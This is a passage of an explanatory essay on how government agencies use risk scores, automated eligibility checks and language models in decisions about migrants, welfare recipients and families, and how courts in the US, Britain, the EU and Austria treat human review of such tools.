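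Screeners rarely hear what happened to the families whose reports they closed, and the county's records include only harm that somebody later reported. The county could learn more by investigating a random tenth of the reports that screeners closed despite a high score, but each investigation would intrude on a family that screeners had seen a reason to leave alone.

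## How agencies respond: fewer options, full automation and language models

When staff don't follow an agency's tool, the agency can also change the software. It can remove the recommendations that staff resist, fully automate the decisions, or buy a program that reads the case notes itself.

### A tool rewritten to suit its users

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gave officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants, a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. It turned database records and interview answers into points, and rated each person's risk of fleeing and risk to public safety as low, medium or high. It then recommended detention without bond, detention with a suggested bond (a sum the person pays to go free while the case continues), release, or referral to a supervisor. Whatever the recommendation, a supervisor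 made the final decision.

Officials in the Obama administration hoped the tool would nudge officers towards detaining fewer people. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) covers 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. Officers and supervisors could reject a recommendation if they typed an explanation, and in late 2012 they did so about 30 percent of the time. They rejected recommendations more often for people the tool rated low-risk than for those it rated high-risk. The administration added, deleted and reweighted items to reduce the rejections, and by the end of 2016 ICE had used 19 versions.

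Some of the disagreement had little to do with the formula. While one version of the formula was in use, the rate of objections fell from 30 percent to just over 15 percent in the year after the 2012 election. Before the 2016 election, it rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent. Koulish and Calvo attribute part of this to politics, since the officers' union had endorsed Donald Trump. They attribute another part to caseloads, because an officer who has just read a violent offender's file may judge the next person more harshly.

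This complicates Green's advice that an agency should improve an algorithm that staff often override, because they may be overriding it either because the formula is bad or because they dislike its purpose. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans 2021) reports that ICE judged the tool by how often its officers overrode it, which gave the designers a reason to recommend whatever supervisors already preferred. ICE could instead have judged it by how many of the people it released missed a hearing or committed a crime.

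Koulish and Evans divide the tool's first years into three periods according to its scoring rules. The percentages below come from their counts of 454,891 final decisions.

| Period | Detained without bond | Detained with bond | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from 2012) | 73% | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| 3 (from February 2015) | 92% | 3% | 6% |

At the start of the third period, ICE removed the bond recommendation. People who were legally eligible for bond now needed a supervisor to offer it unprompted, or had to wait weeks to ask an immigration judge. The tool still recommended release for people it rated low-risk on both counts, but they made up only 4 percent of cases. The change was not due to the software alone. ICE was also concentrating on people with criminal records, and more than half of the people in a national sample were in fast-track proceedings, where detention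 was almost automatic.

### The end of "release"

In early 2017 the new Trump administration called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing migrants while their cases continue. Supervisors began to override the tool much more often for people it rated a low risk to public safety, in about 15 percent of cases in February and almost 40 percent in May. On 5 June ICE reprogrammed the tool so that it could never recommend release. The override rate dropped at once, because the tool no longer made the recommendations that supervisors had been rejecting.

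The department said it had made the change to bring ICE's processes into line with the president's executive order, according to a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. That is a respectable reason, because voters had elected a president who promised stricter enforcement, and a tool that kept recommending the old policy would have contradicted the orders officers received from their managers. The stronger complaint is that the public learned of the change from a Reuters investigation a year later, as The Intercept (2020) recounts.

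In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) estimated the effect by comparing decisions made shortly before and shortly after 5 June. Little else is likely to have changed overnight, so the software probably caused any sudden jump. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than 90 percent of cases.

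Before June, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. Suppose the old tool recommended release for 20 people and officers rejected 12 of those recommendations. The other eight people went free without an override. Once the tool recommended detention for all 20, freeing the same eight people required eight overrides. Officers did override detention recommendations slightly more often after June, but supervisors also became more likely to reverse those overrides.

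Removing the release option therefore did not restrain the officers who had been manipulating the tool, and mostly affected those who had been willing to release people when the tool supported it. Hausman contrasts ICE officers with criminal court judges, who often reject advice to detain, and suggests that the officers follow it because they answer to supervisors. The study can't separate the effect of losing the release option from the effect of changes that ICE made to the flight-risk scores at the same time.

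ICE disputed that the tool could only recommend detention, telling reporters that it could still make recommendations about bond, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. That is hard to reconcile with ICE's own data, in which Koulish and Evans found that the bond recommendation disappeared in 2015. In the New York area, ICE detained without bond about 35 percent of people rated low on both risks in 2014, and all of them by 2018.

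The evidence doesn't prove that risk tools are bad for detained people. Chugh (2022) argues that they can improve the legal protection of migrants in detention, and a score based on stated facts at least gives a lawyer something specific to dispute. But a tool can't protect people this way if it gives everyone the same result.

### The tool since 2017

Some ICE offices responded by not using the tool. The department's inspector general reported in June 2024 that officers had skipped the assessment for 33 percent of detained people in fiscal year 2023 and 43 percent the year before. According to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, Newark and New York completed every required assessment, while Houston completed 31 percent and Denver about a quarter. Officers in Houston said that each office could "do things their way".

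The inspector general worried that ICE was releasing dangerous people, which is the opposite of the researchers' concern. Over two years, officers released about 3 percent of the people whom the tool recommended detaining, and 71 percent of the sampled records gave too little justification for the release. No office had supervised the process since January 2017, and requiring staff to explain each override evidently achieves little if nobody reads the explanations. ICE agreed to appoint a supervising office and to write a formal policy.

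Since then ICE has limited release more directly. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Interim Guidance Regarding Detention Authority for Applicants for Admission* (2025) documents a July 2025 ICE memo that ended bond hearings for many detained people. The government interprets a 30-year-old law as allowing it to hold anyone who crossed the border illegally, even years ago, without a hearing. If that interpretation is right, officers have no choice about whether to release these people, so a risk score is of no use in their cases.

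*ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reports that by September 2026 more than 500 federal judges had ruled against the policy in about 20,000 cases, and nine of 11 appeals courts had rejected the government's reading of the law. *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports that the Court agreed on 1 October to decide the question. If the government loses, ICE will have to decide who stays in detention again, so the design of its tool will once more matter.

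ICE also uses a newer machine-learning tool, the Hurricane Score, which rates migrants it supervises outside detention from one to five on how likely they are to disappear. Officers consider the score when they decide how closely to watch each person. Abhilasha Khanal, writing in the law journal of the American Immigration Lawyers Association, AILA (2026), sets out the case for such tools but rejects them for people seeking asylum. ICE handles hundreds of thousands of cases a year with limited staff, and its offices and officers treat similar people very differently. A score is quick, applies the same criteria everywhere and may draw attention to a risk that a tired officer misses. Khanal objects that ICE doesn't disclose what goes into the score, that the score is based on past enforcement and may repeat its biases, and that it ignores why a person fled their country. The last objection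 applies to any forecast of who will disappear. Disclosing the inputs would partly answer the first without making the score slower.

### South Africa's grant without caseworkers

An agency can avoid overrides altogether by taking caseworkers out of the decision. In May 2020, during the pandemic, South Africa launched its Social Relief of Distress grant for people with no income and no other grant. It pays R370 (about $23) a month. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group. Interviewing each of them for 15 minutes would have taken nearly 4.6 million hours, a year's work for about 2,900 full-time staff, so there was a strong argument for letting computers check applications.

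Regulations passed in April 2022 required people to apply online and, in many cases, treated the computer's result as final. The software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases, and refused anyone who appeared to have an income above R624 a month. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. These figures come from Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) by Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar whose organisation has joined the court case over the grant to advise the judges on the harm such systems can do. The fall doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, but the government's estimate suggests that many people who needed the grant weren't getting it.

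One likely reason is that the software could count any bank deposit as income. Suppose a woman earns R200 from odd jobs and borrows R500 from her sister. Her account shows R700, so the software refuses her. A caseworker could have asked where the R500 came from. Deciding to treat a deposit as income takes as much judgment as asking that question, but somebody made the decision once, for millions of people, before any of them applied. Bovens and Zouridis described this shift to system-level bureaucracy.

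Judgment is also needed again when people complain. If the software wrongly found an income for 5 percent of 18.3 million people, 915,000 of them would have grounds for appeal. If they all appealed and each appeal took half an hour, the work would take 457,500 hours, or a year for about 286 staff. An agency that doesn't budget for this work can keep the saving only if people don't appeal or if software also handles the appeals. South Africa's appeal process was also online-only.

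The High Court in Pretoria ruled on 23 January 2025 that several of the regulations were unconstitutional, including those authorising the automated bank and database checks. It accepted that the government had meant automation to streamline the grant, but found that automation unfairly excluded eligible people. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). Gaffley thinks automated decisions can be lawful, but that the state must monitor them.

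### Australia: Robodebt and disability budgets

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran until 2019, had already shown what can happen when staff stop asking questions. The welfare agency compared the income people reported each fortnight with their yearly total from the tax office. If the two didn't match, staff had previously been able to check with employers. Under Robodebt, if the person couldn't produce old payslips, software spread the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in half a year and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that it could not lawfully raise a debt on averaging alone, and it later cancelled or refunded more than A$1.7 billion in debts. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel",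 and in 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

The country's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) has since planned to automate a harder decision. It pays for support that is "reasonable and necessary" for a person with a disability, a standard much like the one for Ben's allowance. Planners have applied it by reading reports from doctors and therapists. Under the new plan, an assessor interviews the person with a structured questionnaire, and a computer program turns the answers into a budget. Guardian Australia reported in December 2025, from an internal briefing, that staff would be unable to change the budget the program produced. A tribunal hearing an appeal could send the person back for another assessment but could not set a different amount.

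The government has serious reasons for this. People with similar disabilities have received very different budgets, and those who could afford specialist reports had an advantage. A single, publicly funded questionnaire could be fairer. The scheme's cost has also grown quickly, and ministers worry about abuse. In July 2026 the minister, Jenny McAllister, accused some plan managers, the private firms that handle participants' payments, of poor service, conflicts of interest and, in the worst cases, facilitating wrongdoing.

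Weisenberger (2026) interviewed plan managers for *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target* and argues that the government's plan to let an algorithm set care budgets will damage people's lives without fixing the design of the system. Plan managers stand to lose business from the overhaul, so their evidence needs some caution, but nobody would have the power to correct the result for a person whose needs don't fit the questionnaire.

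If the plan goes ahead as the Guardian described it, the assessor's answers will be the only part of the process that a sympathetic official can influence. Wisconsin's caseworkers were in the same position with their foster-care ratings, and they changed them. An Australian assessor may meet each person only once, and so have less reason and less knowledge to help. The government can still expect some inflated answers, and fairly few complaints about them.

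### Software that reads and writes case notes

Points tables and risk scores need facts entered in fixed fields. Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, can process the free text in which caseworkers record most of what they know.

Governments are adopting language models quickly. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence of all kinds in 2025 (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026, *Building and Governing AI Systems*). States use it to process benefit documents, detect fraud and check eligibility. Maryland has hired the AI developer Anthropic to build an assistant that helps residents apply for food, health and cash benefits and helps caseworkers verify documents. Staff there process more than 150,000 documents a month by hand, which would take 5,000 hours at two minutes each. There is usually a right answer to whether a payslip matches a form, so a supervisor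 can measure the software's errors by rechecking a sample.

A summary of a conversation is harder to check. Many British councils now give social workers programs that record a visit, transcribe it and draft the notes. For *Scribe and Prejudice?* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers at councils in England and Scotland. They described benefits such as less time spent on paperwork and more attention for the person in front of them. They also described errors, and one said a summary had indicated suicidal thoughts that the client had never mentioned.

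A false sentence like that affects later decisions in the same way as a false rating on a form, but nobody chose it, so no caseworker knows that it needs explaining. A caseworker will catch it if she reads the draft soon after the visit and remembers the conversation, but she may miss it if she has eighty files and approves the draft on Friday. The study rests on interviews, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often.

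### Tracking families through their case notes

A large child welfare agency in Canada wanted to know why some families stayed under its supervision so long. Unnecessary supervision intrudes on a family and takes caseworkers away from other families. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with the agency's staff to see whether language models could follow a family's progress. Their co-authors included Saxena and Guha, who studied the Wisconsin agency.

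Each family has a service plan listing activities, such as learning to control anger, and caseworkers write notes on every visit and phone call. The records of 720 families contained 52,748 notes. The researchers chose 100 families, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths. They used Llama 3.1, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, so that the records never left the agency's control. The model summarised each note, then classified the summary as showing progress on a planned activity or not. One researcher read all 6,031 notes and classified them the same way, consulting agency staff about unclear ones.

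The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.604 for cases that lasted up to 145 days, 0.402 for cases of 233 to 387 days and 0.470 for the longest cases. If about half the notes are relevant, a kappa of 0.6 means the model and the researcher agreed on roughly 80 notes in 100, and 0.4 means roughly 70. In longer cases, the model more often found progress where the researcher saw none.

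So the model was least reliable on the long cases that prompted the study. These involved more court hearings, outside services and visits with children living away from home. In the longest cases, fewer notes concerned the plan, even by the researcher's reading, because new problems had made it outdated. For example, a plan might call for better visits between a parent and child, and then a court puts the parent under house arrest. A caseworker sees at once that the plan no longer fits, but a program that checks only whether a note shows progress on the plan will classify the family as stalled.

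Moon and colleagues conclude that such tools can flag progress or a lack of it, but fail where a case calls for professional judgment, which is where caseworkers would most like help. The conclusion about failure will become outdated sooner, because Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and much more capable models now exist, though an agency that won't send records outside its own computers may not be able to use the best of them. The comparison also lacks a figure for how closely experienced caseworkers agree with each other. If two of them agreed at only 0.6 on the long cases, a model at 0.4 would look much better than it does against an assumed perfect reader.

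Tracking would also change what caseworkers write. If managers use the model to find stalled cases, a caseworker who wants to keep a case open or avoid questions about it will learn to mention the plan in every note.

### A standard that a machine applies

Ben's agency could give a language model his caseworker's notes and instruct it to pay what his needs reasonably require. The model would find the broken nights and the lost shift, propose perhaps $1,000, and explain why in a paragraph. The instruction is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because the agency would no longer have to list in advance which needs count. The model would also make the standard cheap to apply, which undermines the economic argument for rules.

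The table below adds a model to the earlier comparison of working hours. The standard still takes 50 hours to draft, but the model does the assessment and a caseworker spends 15 minutes checking it.

| Cases | Points table (hours) | Standard, applied by a caseworker (hours) | Standard, applied by a model and checked (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 520 | 130 | 60 |
| 300 | 650 | 650 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,050 | 300 |

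The model is the better option at every size, as long as a 15-minute check is enough. That may be long enough to notice that the model has confused two brothers, but it probably isn't long enough to judge whether $1,000 is right for a child the checker has never met. If the checker also does the full two-hour assessment, the agency saves nothing.

*Judge AI* (2025), by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, compares how a language model and judges handle such instructions. Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a mock war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether precedent supported the lower court. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges' decisions but not the model's. The model followed precedent, as law students had done, and no rewording of its instructions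 made it behave more like a judge.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) compared GPT-5 with human judges by reusing an experiment in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law governed a claim over a car accident. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule and others a more flexible standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

An agency that wants to treat similar families alike will find this attractive, with good reason, since the judges got the law right only about half the time. But the researchers decided which answers were correct, and under a flexible standard some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings. Ben's case has no single correct answer, because reasonable caseworkers could pay $800 or $1,000. A model that always chose $1,000 would be following an unwritten rule, much as a hurried caseworker does.

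The agency would find it hard to say what that rule was. Moon and colleagues tried several wordings of their question before choosing one, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. The person who writes the prompt therefore has some of the discretion that form designers had over the points table, but is less able to predict what each choice will do. Talbert argues that US agencies should disclose the design features that steer their officials' decisions and consider public consultation before making major changes to them. That would cover a decision like ICE's deliberate removal of an option. It would be much harder to apply if a supplier switched to a newer model and Ben's payment changed without anyone at the agency deciding that it should.

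## When the law treats a tool's output as the decision

If Ben's payment changes because a supplier has updated its model, his foster mother may want a court to tell her who made the decision. The agency will probably answer that his caseworker did, because she approved it. To test that answer, judges must ask whether the caseworker decides or just passes on what the tool produced, which is also what researchers ask when they sit in on caseworkers' meetings. They can't settle this from the agency's manual, so the answer depends heavily on what staff actually do.

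### A table of fines that almost nobody departed from

US federal agencies usually have to publish a binding rule in draft and consider public comments before adopting it. They don't have to do this for a policy statement, which only announces how an agency expects to use its discretion. An agency can therefore avoid consulting the public by calling a rule a policy statement.

In 1991 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters and telephone companies, issued a table of fines without consulting anyone. By law, it had to consider the gravity of each violation, the offender's record and ability to pay, and "such other matters as justice may require", and until then it had done this case by case. The table set a starting fine for each type of violation. The fine for a false distress call, for example, started at $80,000 for a telephone company and $20,000 for a broadcaster.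 The table also listed adjustments, such as a cut of 30 to 60 percent for good faith. The Commission called the table a policy statement and repeated 12 times that it could depart from it.

In *United States Telephone Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), a telephone industry group sued and the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the Commission's table. The judges doubted that an agency would publish such a detailed scheme unless it meant to limit its own discretion. They also noted that the Commission had used the table in more than 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in eight, or less than 3 percent.

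The judges asked whether each of the eight departures showed someone using discretion over the amount of the fine, and they accepted at most one. In three, officials had calculated the fine exactly as the table required and then dropped the case. In a fourth, a ship's owner paid $50,000 instead of $155,000 because of a separate policy on certificates that expire at sea. In three more, officials used the starting fine but left out an increase. The last was a fine of $1,000 where the table started at $8,000, and even that reduction might have come from the table's own adjustments. The judges' approach is consistent with Schauer's warning that counting departures isn't enough.

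The ruling also shows why it matters whether a guideline is binding. The telephone companies asked the Commission to reconsider the table, under which they paid four times as much as broadcasters for the same conduct. The Commission told them to raise such concerns in individual cases. But when somebody facing a fine argued that the table's amount was unfair, the Commission's staff replied that the time to object had been when the Commission issued the table. The court accused the Commission of trying to "avoid defense of its policy at any stage". Ben's foster mother would be in the same position if her caseworker told her that the points table was fixed and the head office said it was only guidance.

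Under the ruling, the Commission could still adopt such a table after hearing the public's objections. In 1995 it opened a proceeding to write the fines into its rules (Federal Register, 1997).

### From a table to software

Citron extended this reasoning to software in 2008. When programmers change the substance of a policy while encoding it, as they did in Colorado, they in effect make rules without giving the public a chance to comment.

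An Arkansas case came close to her argument. In 2016 the state stopped letting nurses judge how many hours of home care a disabled person needed and used a formula instead. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the formula, after patients argued that the public notice had not properly described the change. That formula openly fixed the hours, and cases are harder when staff can officially overrule the tool.

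Talbert proposes a test for those. A tool's design should count as a possible rule when three things are true:

- officials must use the tool for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests;
- its design limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them across cases;
- the result becomes part of the official record that a court reviews.

Minor changes to a screen would not qualify. Federal law exempts rules of procedure from consultation, so an agency could reply that its software only organises the work. Talbert answers that an examiner can adjust her reasoning to the case in front of her but can't adjust a constraint built into the software.

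The test is easiest to apply to the tool that US immigration officers use, which lost its "release" option in 2017. Officers could still release people, but they seldom overrode a recommendation to detain, so the judges who examined the table of fines might well have found the tool binding in practice. It was not binding before the change, when officers rejected most of its recommendations to release. The tool could therefore be a rule when it recommended detention and a guideline when it recommended release, even though officers could override both.

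An agency may not have to consult on a tool even if the tool is binding. The federal statute exempts matters relating to public benefits and grants, although other laws require some benefits agencies to consult. The statute also doesn't apply to the states, which have their own procedures.

### Policies that leave no room for exceptions

Courts in Britain and other common-law countries hold that when parliament gives an official a choice, she can't lawfully apply a policy so rigidly that she refuses to consider exceptions. Lawyers call this fettering discretion. Consulting the public beforehand wouldn't make it lawful, because she would still have given up a choice that parliament told her to make.

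The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The Board could pay firms grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and it lost the case. Lord Reid thought that a department with many similar applications would naturally develop a policy precise enough to be called a rule. He saw nothing wrong with that if the department was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

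An agency could therefore refuse all 300 applicants and still act lawfully, provided that it had considered what they said. A record without exceptions is a reason to suspect that it hadn't, but not proof. The doctrine is a bigger obstacle for agencies whose software gives staff nowhere to put a new argument. Suppose the law lets a caseworker pay what a child reasonably needs. If she tells Ben's foster mother that the system has no field for broken nights, she isn't listening in Lord Reid's sense, however sympathetic she is.

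The doctrine only protects discretion that the legislature has granted. An agency can escape it by persuading legislators to fix the payment by law.

### When calculating a score counts as deciding

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this right as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains.

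There are three exceptions: a contract makes the automated decision necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. Such a law must protect people's interests, at least by letting them ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The ruling greatly limited the argument that a decision is not "solely" automated if a clerk looks at a score and then refuses a loan. SCHUFA used personal data to calculate how likely people were to repay, and sent the result to lenders. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

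The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Because a computer did all the calculating, that decision was solely automated, even though a bank employee dealt with the application afterwards. The judges' main reason was that customers would otherwise struggle to get an explanation of their score. The bureau would say it hadn't decided anything, and the bank, which had, generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

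### Austria's jobseekers

Two weeks later, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, applied the SCHUFA judgment to a public agency. Its ruling, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), concerned AMAS, a system the public employment service had been developing since 2016. The service had planned to require its advisers to use AMAS from January 2021.

AMAS estimated how likely a jobseeker was to work for a certain number of days within a set period. It used ten factors: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring responsibilities, occupation, previous career, the regional job market, and length of registration. It then rated the person's chances as high, medium or low. The middle group was to get the most support. Those in the low group could still use 90 to 95 percent of the support measures, but not the expensive specialist training, according to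 PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

Under their written instructions, advisers were to treat the result as a starting point. An adviser had to discuss the jobseeker's wishes, career and reasons for being out of work, and go over the calculated chances with them. She then chose the group herself. If the jobseeker disagreed with her assessment, she had to record this in their support agreement. AMAS left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing, so an adviser who followed the instructions would often learn something relevant that was missing from the calculation.

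Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020. It argued that no law clearly authorised this kind of profiling, and warned that advisers with less time for each interview would routinely accept the calculated value. A lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, lifted the ban that December because the instructions left the final decision to the adviser. The court thought the risk of routine acceptance was a separate question, about whether the service enforced its instructions.

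After SCHUFA, the supreme court could not accept that answer, because the bank in that case also had the final word. Instructions and training might show that advisers did not rely on AMAS alone, but AMAS could still have been decisive. The lower court had not established what other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them, so it had to re-examine the case. The supreme court added that if AMAS did count as the decision, nothing in the statute governing the employment service authorised it. The statute was clear enough to let the service process the data, but Article 22 required more.

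The ruling also went further than SCHUFA. In SCHUFA, the credit bureau and the bank were separate organisations, but here the employment service both calculated the score and employed the advisers. An agency therefore can't avoid the problem by keeping the tool and the official in the same organisation.

In September 2025 the lower court again decided for the employment service. In PPC Land's account, it found that advisers' involvement was "not merely formal", and that they were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated value. Several practical details supported this:

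- the software could not overwrite an adviser's correction;
- advisers could see an explanation of each classification and ask a colleague in their office to check it;
- the service tracked how often advisers changed the result, so that it could step in if somebody accepted it routinely.

The last of these is the opposite of the Polish arrangement, in which the software warned counsellors that it recorded every change. Austrian managers would have looked for advisers who made too few changes.

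The ruling's weakness is that compulsory use never began. A voluntary pilot had started in late 2018, but nobody could observe whether hundreds of busy advisers would follow their instructions once they had to use the system. The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations, and the court replied that nothing indicated these advisers would. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), writing before the ruling, saw the appeal of efficiency and objectivity but also significant risks to data protection, transparency and fair procedure. On this evidence, the court's finding supports the system's design more than a claim about how advisers would have used it.

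Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court allowed no ordinary appeal, although the authority could still try an extraordinary one. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the 2020 ban had forced the employment service to delete everything connected with AMAS, which had cost about €2.5 million. Although the service won the case, its head, Johannes Kopf, said he would not revive the system, and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations.

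### Newer laws in the EU and Britain

A successor that used AI might also fall under the EU's AI Act, which regulates a system's design as well as its use. The Act's high-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

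These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

Article 14 requires that someone be able to override the system, but Polish counsellors could do that too. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. It therefore probably wouldn't cover a formula like Wisconsin's for foster payments, even though caseworkers can't change the result, but it could cover a statistical score that staff mostly ignore.

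Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. European regulators had advised in 2018 that a token gesture was not enough, and that the reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision. The Act writes a version of this into law and lets ministers specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

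The Act changed the rules for fully automated decisions more than it changed the definition of one. The general prohibition now covers only significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, an organisation can automate fully if it informs people and lets them comment, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. An agency that handles parking permits therefore faces smaller legal consequences if its reviewers do nothing useful. Assessing Ben's needs, or a disabled adult's, would usually involve health data, so the definition would still matter a great deal in those cases.

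### The conflict with consistency

Suppose that staff have accepted a tool's result in 299 of 300 cases. The same figure raises a different problem in each legal system.

| Law | What the figure suggests | How the agency could respond |
|---|---|---|
| US consultation requirement | The tool is a binding rule | Consult the public and adopt it openly as a rule |
| Ban on fettering | Staff may have stopped considering exceptions | Show that they weighed each new argument |
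| GDPR, Article 22 | The score may be the decision | Show that staff rely on other information, or obtain a law that authorises the tool |
| UK Act of 2025 | Human involvement may not be meaningful | Provide the safeguards, or meet the stricter conditions for sensitive data |

A manager who bought the tool so that families in the same situation would get the same answer will see it as a success that caseworkers followed the tool in 299 of 300 cases. She may also want to require a memo with each override or have auditors query the one exception, but those steps make a court more likely to regard the tool as the decision-maker. If she instead tells staff to use their own judgment, the tool is easier to defend in court, but two caseworkers may again pay Ben's foster mother different amounts.

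An agency can resolve the conflict by asking for legal authority to let the tool decide. This is more honest, because the public can then argue about the formula itself, but it doesn't guarantee a fair formula. South Africa's regulations expressly authorised automated checks on grant applicants, and a court still struck them down for excluding eligible people.

Laws that give weight to discretion don't require staff to use it well. A judge who overrides release recommendations mostly for Black defendants is still involved in the decision. An agency could also ask its staff to change one result in ten to make its records look better in court, whether or not the changes were improvements.

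### Reviewers in name only

The rulings partly answer Green's objection that unthinking approval can satisfy a human oversight requirement, because both courts cared about what officials did with their formal power. The Commission's 12 reminders that it had discretion did not persuade the American judges, and the Austrian supreme court refused to treat the adviser's final word as conclusive.

But courts can examine only the cases that people bring. A jobseeker who doesn't know that a score exists won't ask how much it influenced her adviser. The telephone companies had a trade association, published decisions, and lawyers who could go through the alleged departures one by one, and few people on benefits have anything comparable.

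It is also hard to prove that a reviewer contributes nothing. Suppose that advisers agree with a score for 95 of 100 jobseekers. If they would have classified those 95 the same way without it, the score decided very little. If they would have done so for only 70, the score changed the classification of 25 people, and a court could reasonably say that the advisers drew strongly on it. The final records would be identical in both cases. An agency could tell them apart by having advisers write down a provisional classification before they open the score, much as the screening teams in Douglas County discussed each report first. This takes extra time, and it could show that advisers rely heavily on the score, which the agency might not welcome.

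Records can also mislead a court in the other direction. A Wisconsin caseworker who raises a rating to get a higher payment has made the decision herself, but the agency could not convince a judge of that unless she admitted changing the rating.
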